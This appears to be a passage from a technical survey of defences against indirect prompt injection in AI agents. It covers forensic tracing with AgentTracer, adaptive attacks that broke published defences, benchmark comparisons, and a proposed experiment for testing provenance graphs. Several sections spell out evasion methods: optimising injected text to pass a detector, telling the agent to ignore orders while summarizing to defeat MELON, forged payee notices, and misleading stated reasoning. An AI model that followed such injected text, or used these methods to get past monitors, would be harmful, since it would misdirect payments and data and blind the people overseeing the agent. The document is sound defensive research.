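The monitor also keeps a tamper-evident log. Each entry includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An operator who controls the whole log could still hide a change by recomputing every later hash, unless someone else holds a copy of the latest one.

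### AgentTracer reads the agent's reasoning after an attack

Some malicious calls have no arguments to trace. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. An instruction on the release page makes the agent register the attacker's access key and, a few calls later, clear its working memory. The call that clears the memory takes no arguments, so a graph of argument sources can't connect it to the page.

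AgentTracer is meant for investigators who want to know what caused a suspicious call. A language model reads each piece of the agent's logged reasoning and extracts the resources behind the decision, the intended operation and the expected result. AgentTracer then matches the operation to a successful call in the log, and the resources to objects that earlier calls returned. If the agent wrote that it was adding the key because the release page required it, and the log contains both the page and the call, the graph gets an edge from the page to the new key.

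Next, AgentTracer compares the operation, its target and its conditions with what the user authorized, and marks any edge that deviates. It follows the marked edges back from the suspicious call. If they lead to an outside text, it reports that text as the source of the injection. Otherwise it doesn't report an injection, because the agent may have made a mistake.

Yao and colleagues tested it on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with 9,000 ordinary tool calls. AgentTracer found the exact log line where the injection entered in 94.2% of the attacks. On 100 attacks, they also compared it with other systems, rebuilding those without complete public code from their papers:

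| System | Entry point found | Attack calls recovered | Share of reported calls that belonged to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| AuthGraph | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |

AgentArmor recovered the most attack calls, but nearly half of the calls it reported were unrelated. This suggests that its graph builder draws too many edges. However, the result depends on how faithfully the team rebuilt AgentArmor, which is designed to block calls rather than investigate them.

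The reasoning records helped a lot. When the team replaced the extracted links with links between consecutive calls in a separate test, the share of entry points found fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of attack calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. On runs without attacks, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate edges (3.5%).

An attacker can still influence the extraction step. Yao and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the logs, but an injection that hijacks the agent can influence the reasoning recorded in them. Matching the reasoning to logged calls can expose an invented call or resource, but not a false reason. Suppose the agent had written that it was adding the key because the user's task required it. AgentTracer should still mark the key as unauthorized, but it would trace the key to the user's request instead of the release page and wouldn't report an injection.

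This can happen even when the agent isn't deceived, since the models that Gema and colleagues tested acknowledged the influence of tool outputs less often than that of the user's messages. The team knows that stated reasoning can be unfaithful, but it tested with existing attacks on agents, not with text written to mislead the extraction model.

### What a log can and can't settle

A complete log can show which call returned which text, what arguments each call received, and what was in the agent's context at each decision. An agent can't act on text it hasn't yet received, so the record of its context limits which texts could have influenced a decision. In the meeting-room example, the log would show that the newsletter had no effect on the date lookup, because the lookup came first, but it couldn't rule out an effect on the booking.

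Searching the log for copied values can narrow the possibilities further. If a long account number appears in only one earlier text, the agent almost certainly got it there. A match on a common name or a small amount is much weaker evidence. Even a certain match shows only where the value came from, not why the agent decided to make a payment.

A log also cannot show which of two texts caused an action when both call for it, as when the user and the landlord's email both ask the agent to pay the rent. To find out, someone would have to run the model again without the email, which requires the full context of the decision, the model version and its settings, all of which the software can save.

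## What do the tests show about attackers who know the defence?

Most of the injection defences that researchers have tried to break have failed, including several that stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. Defences in which ordinary code checks where a value came from have held up much better than those that need a model's judgement while the agent runs. AgentArmor's graph builder relies on a model's judgement, and nobody appears to have published a test of it using text written to mislead it.

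### Why fixed attacks reveal so little

AgentArmor's 3% attack success rate is an average over a fixed set of attacks. Let p(a) be the chance that attack text a gets past a defence, and let A be the set of texts in the benchmark. The test estimates

(1/|A|) Σ p(a), summed over the texts in A,

whereas an attacker who can keep trying moves towards the highest p(a) among all the texts they could write. A defence that fails on one wording in a thousand would score 0.1% in the test, yet fail every time against someone who had found that wording.

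The average is even less informative for a graph builder, since none of the texts in the set was written to mislead one.

### What happened to other defences

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on 100 cases. They assumed that the attacker had the models' weights and could use them to search for a string to add to the injected order. When the defence included a detector, the search minimized a combined loss:

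L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect.

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, L_detect is low when the detector is likely to pass the text as harmless, and α sets the balance between them. All eight defences let through more than half of the adapted attacks. One defence asked a language model whether a text contained an attack. With the small model Vicuna-7B, it caught 34% of the original attacks but none of the adapted ones.

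The same search would work in principle on a graph builder if L_detect were replaced by a loss that is low when the builder records the user as the cause. But outsiders don't have the weights of most commercial models, and the agents in this study ran on two small models that are now well out of date.

A larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and a competition with over 500 human participants. The attacks did not depend on small models and, in most cases, did not need the weights. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that change only the prompt, attack success rates rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from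 2% to 96%. Judging by its scores, this is the same SecAlign that matched AuthGraph's utility on AgentDojo.

An attack on a defence called MELON matters for any method that measures influence by rerunning the agent. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from injected text. An automated search for attacks beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. Success rose to 95% when the search was given a description of the defence and found a simple trick: telling the agent to ignore the injected order if it was summarizing the text.

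A similar trick might work on CausalArmor, which compares how much a call depends on the user's request and on each tool result. If the injected order applies only when the user has made a certain request, removing that request also makes the call unlikely, so the call no longer appears to depend much more on the email than on the request.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because models that grade attacks can be fooled. AgentArmor's published rates rely on a model's grading.

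None of the 12 defences tracks provenance, so these results don't predict how often a graph builder would fail. They do show that a defence can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still give almost no protection against a determined attacker.

### Adaptive attacks on systems that track origins

*AutoDojo* includes several defences closer to AgentArmor. Its attacker sees only whether each attempt succeeded. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier attempts, guesses why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. Six rounds were enough for these results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

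| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier deletes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A model removes instructions from tool results | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | A model checks actions against a plan and looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

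The adaptive attack didn't raise the success rate against Progent, where a model updates the policy but code enforces it. CaMeL and ROPE also resisted adaptive attacks well, since rewording an injection doesn't change where a value came from. AutoDojo found that adaptive attacks generally gain more against systems that consult a model during the run, as DRIFT does, although the success rate against DRIFT stayed in single digits. AgentArmor also consults a model during the run.

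The results warrant some caution because four of the six researchers also developed ROPE. But two of them also worked on PIGuard and DRIFT, and they published the attacks that weakened both.

In one successful attack, the injection doesn't look like an order. A user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker adds a new payee account and a notice that the payment destination has changed. PIGuard finds nothing to delete, and the agent pays the attacker. AgentArmor's builder could also attribute this payment to the user's request, because the bill looks like an observation that only supplies a value. The account number's low integrity wouldn't stop the payment if the rules let the agent pay bills from files.

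Some evidence also suggests that it is hard to fool two models with one text. When the team gave the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it had started writing text that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against PIGuard with a different search that also used its scores, so the difficulty may only increase the effort an attack takes.

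### What AgentDyn adds

AgentDyn keeps AgentDojo's standard attack, but its tasks are longer and all require replanning, so it mainly tests how much useful work a defence allows. Li and colleagues report that an average task also gives the agent 33 tools, compared with 20 in AgentDojo, and involves about three applications instead of one or two.

The test environment is also more realistic. Web pages arrive as HTML, and any injections appear only in the advertising banners. In AgentDojo, by contrast, an injection can appear in the main text of a website belonging to a harmless user called Dora, so a defence cannot tell whether Dora wrote it.

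Wang, Li and Tian compared defences on both benchmarks in the AuthGraph paper. These are their figures for GPT-4o, with utility measured without attacks:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attack success | AgentDojo: utility | AgentDyn: attack success | AgentDyn: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
| DRIFT | 2% | 70% | 1% | 30% |
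| SecAlign | 2% | 76% | 9% | 55% |

CaMeL's zero attack success rate on AgentDyn is weak evidence of security, because the agent completed no tasks and so gave an attacker little to hijack. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to its fixed program, which can't adapt to what the agent finds. With so many tools available, Progent assigns some permissions wrongly, and the errors build up until it blocks nearly every useful tool. The size of the loss depends on the agent, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Progent completed 25% of the tasks. DRIFT can revise its plan but still relies heavily on the first version.

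The comparison comes from Wang, Li and Tian, who are promoting their own defence, which kept 51% utility on AgentDyn. They say that every system ran under identical settings, but their AgentDyn figures for all four rival defences match those in an earlier paper by Li and colleagues after rounding, so they may have taken them from there. The SecAlign row also can't be a GPT-4o result, because SecAlign is a separate model based on Llama 3.3 70B. The Li who led the earlier paper isn't a neutral source either, as the lead author of both AgentDyn and DRIFT.

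Neither team tested AgentArmor. Choosing whether to allow delegated instructions would probably be even harder on AgentDyn, where every task contains a helpful instruction from a third party.

### What newer models change

Most published results for these defences come from agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues chose older models partly because developers have probably trained newer ones on the standard attacks. They also concede that their attacks are relatively weak against the latest models.

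Results for 2026 models vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

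If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 30 would succeed 99.7% of the time. The success rate rose much more slowly over repeated attempts, which suggests that some scenarios are easy to attack while attacks almost always fail in others. A single average therefore obscures the easy scenarios, which an attacker would look for.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the system card, adaptive attacks in coding succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. But *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent that found a 0.00% attack success rate. A researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly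 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

Better agents make fewer malicious calls for a graph builder to catch, which also makes the builder harder to test. At a success rate of 0.41%, researchers would need about 24,000 attempts to collect 100 hijacked runs. A newer model might also make a better builder, since training against injections should help it ignore orders in an email. That training may help less with the altered bill, which contains false evidence instead of an order.

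### No benchmark with a complete set of known links

Testing the graph builder requires traces whose correct edges are known. In their provenance survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that covers the whole chain from evidence and tool outputs through memory and actions to error recovery. They started with 15 well-known works and followed citations in both directions until they had 71, including benchmarks that they grouped into 25 catalogue entries.

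They then checked what each benchmark had released. The top rating for provenance links required correct labels for at least three of nine types of link, such as "supports", "depends on" and "triggers", and no benchmark earned it. Citation benchmarks label which source supports a claim, taint benchmarks such as TaintBench label whether a source influenced an action, and debugging benchmarks label the step responsible for a failure. No benchmark measured whether an agent repaired the damage.

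The finding applies only to the works in the catalogue. Wang and colleagues warn that their search wasn't exhaustive and that no second person independently checked the ratings. But the catalogue includes AgentDojo, which most of these defences use. AgentDojo has no labels for individual edges, so it can show that a payment went through but not which edge the graph builder got wrong.

### The experiment that is missing

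Researchers can get traces with known causes by replacing the agent with a script. For example, if the script pays whatever account an email names, its code shows that the email caused the payment. A script also removes the need to wait for a modern agent to obey an injection. The researchers would write the stated reasoning themselves, in honest and misleading versions. They would also need real runs, where they could remove one text at a time and see whether the action changes, although this misses redundant causes.

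Because some links will remain disputed, Wang and colleagues suggest scoring links individually and giving less weight to those on which human reviewers disagree. They also advise scoring logged links separately from inferred ones, because a builder could otherwise get a high score mostly from calls and outputs that the software had recorded.

The builder would then read each trace in four versions: unchanged, with harmless filler, with an instruction addressed to the builder, and with false evidence about the cause. The filler should be as long as the hostile text, to show whether length alone causes errors. An adaptive search would develop the hostile text on one set of traces, and the researchers would test it on another. For each version they would calculate

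precision = correct edges drawn / all edges drawn,

recall = correct edges drawn / all edges that should be there.

Finally, they would apply the same security rules to the correct graph and to the builder's graph. A call that the rules block only on the correct graph is a missed attack, and a call that they block only on the builder's graph is a false alarm.

These verdicts are essential because recall can be high even when attacks get through. In an invented example, 1,000 injections produce 400 hijacked runs, each with one malicious call and 20 edges that the graph should contain. Three of those edges run from the attacker's email to the nodes for the tool name, receiver and amount. The call gets through only if the builder omits all three edges and treats those three nodes as trusted.

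| Invented case | Edges omitted, out of 8,000 | Recall | Malicious calls allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions scattered at random | 160 | 98% | almost none | about 0% |
| The same number, but 120 of them hide the email in 40 calls | 160 | 98% | 40 | 4% |
| Hostile text hides the email in 200 calls, with 40 other omissions | 640 | 92% | 200 | 20% |

The first two cases have identical recall, but in one of them 40 attacks succeed. In the second case, the builder omits only 2% of all edges but 10% of the untrusted edges that lead to sensitive calls. Researchers should therefore report recall for those edges separately.

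A low rate of invented edges can also lead the defence to block a much larger share of harmless runs. Suppose the builder wrongly links untrusted text to 1% of the nodes that the rules test, and a harmless run has five calls with three of these nodes each. If the errors are independent, the defence would block about 14% of such runs.

The last step is to rerun a real agent with the hostile text. Suppose this text hijacks 250 of 1,000 runs, down from 400, but still hides the email in half of the hijacked runs. The attacker would succeed 125 times, far more often than with text that hijacks more runs but rarely gets past the builder.

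A small test wouldn't rule this out. Even if the builder made no mistakes in 100 independent attacked traces, its true error rate on such traces could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That limit would apply only to the kinds of hostile text the researchers had tried.
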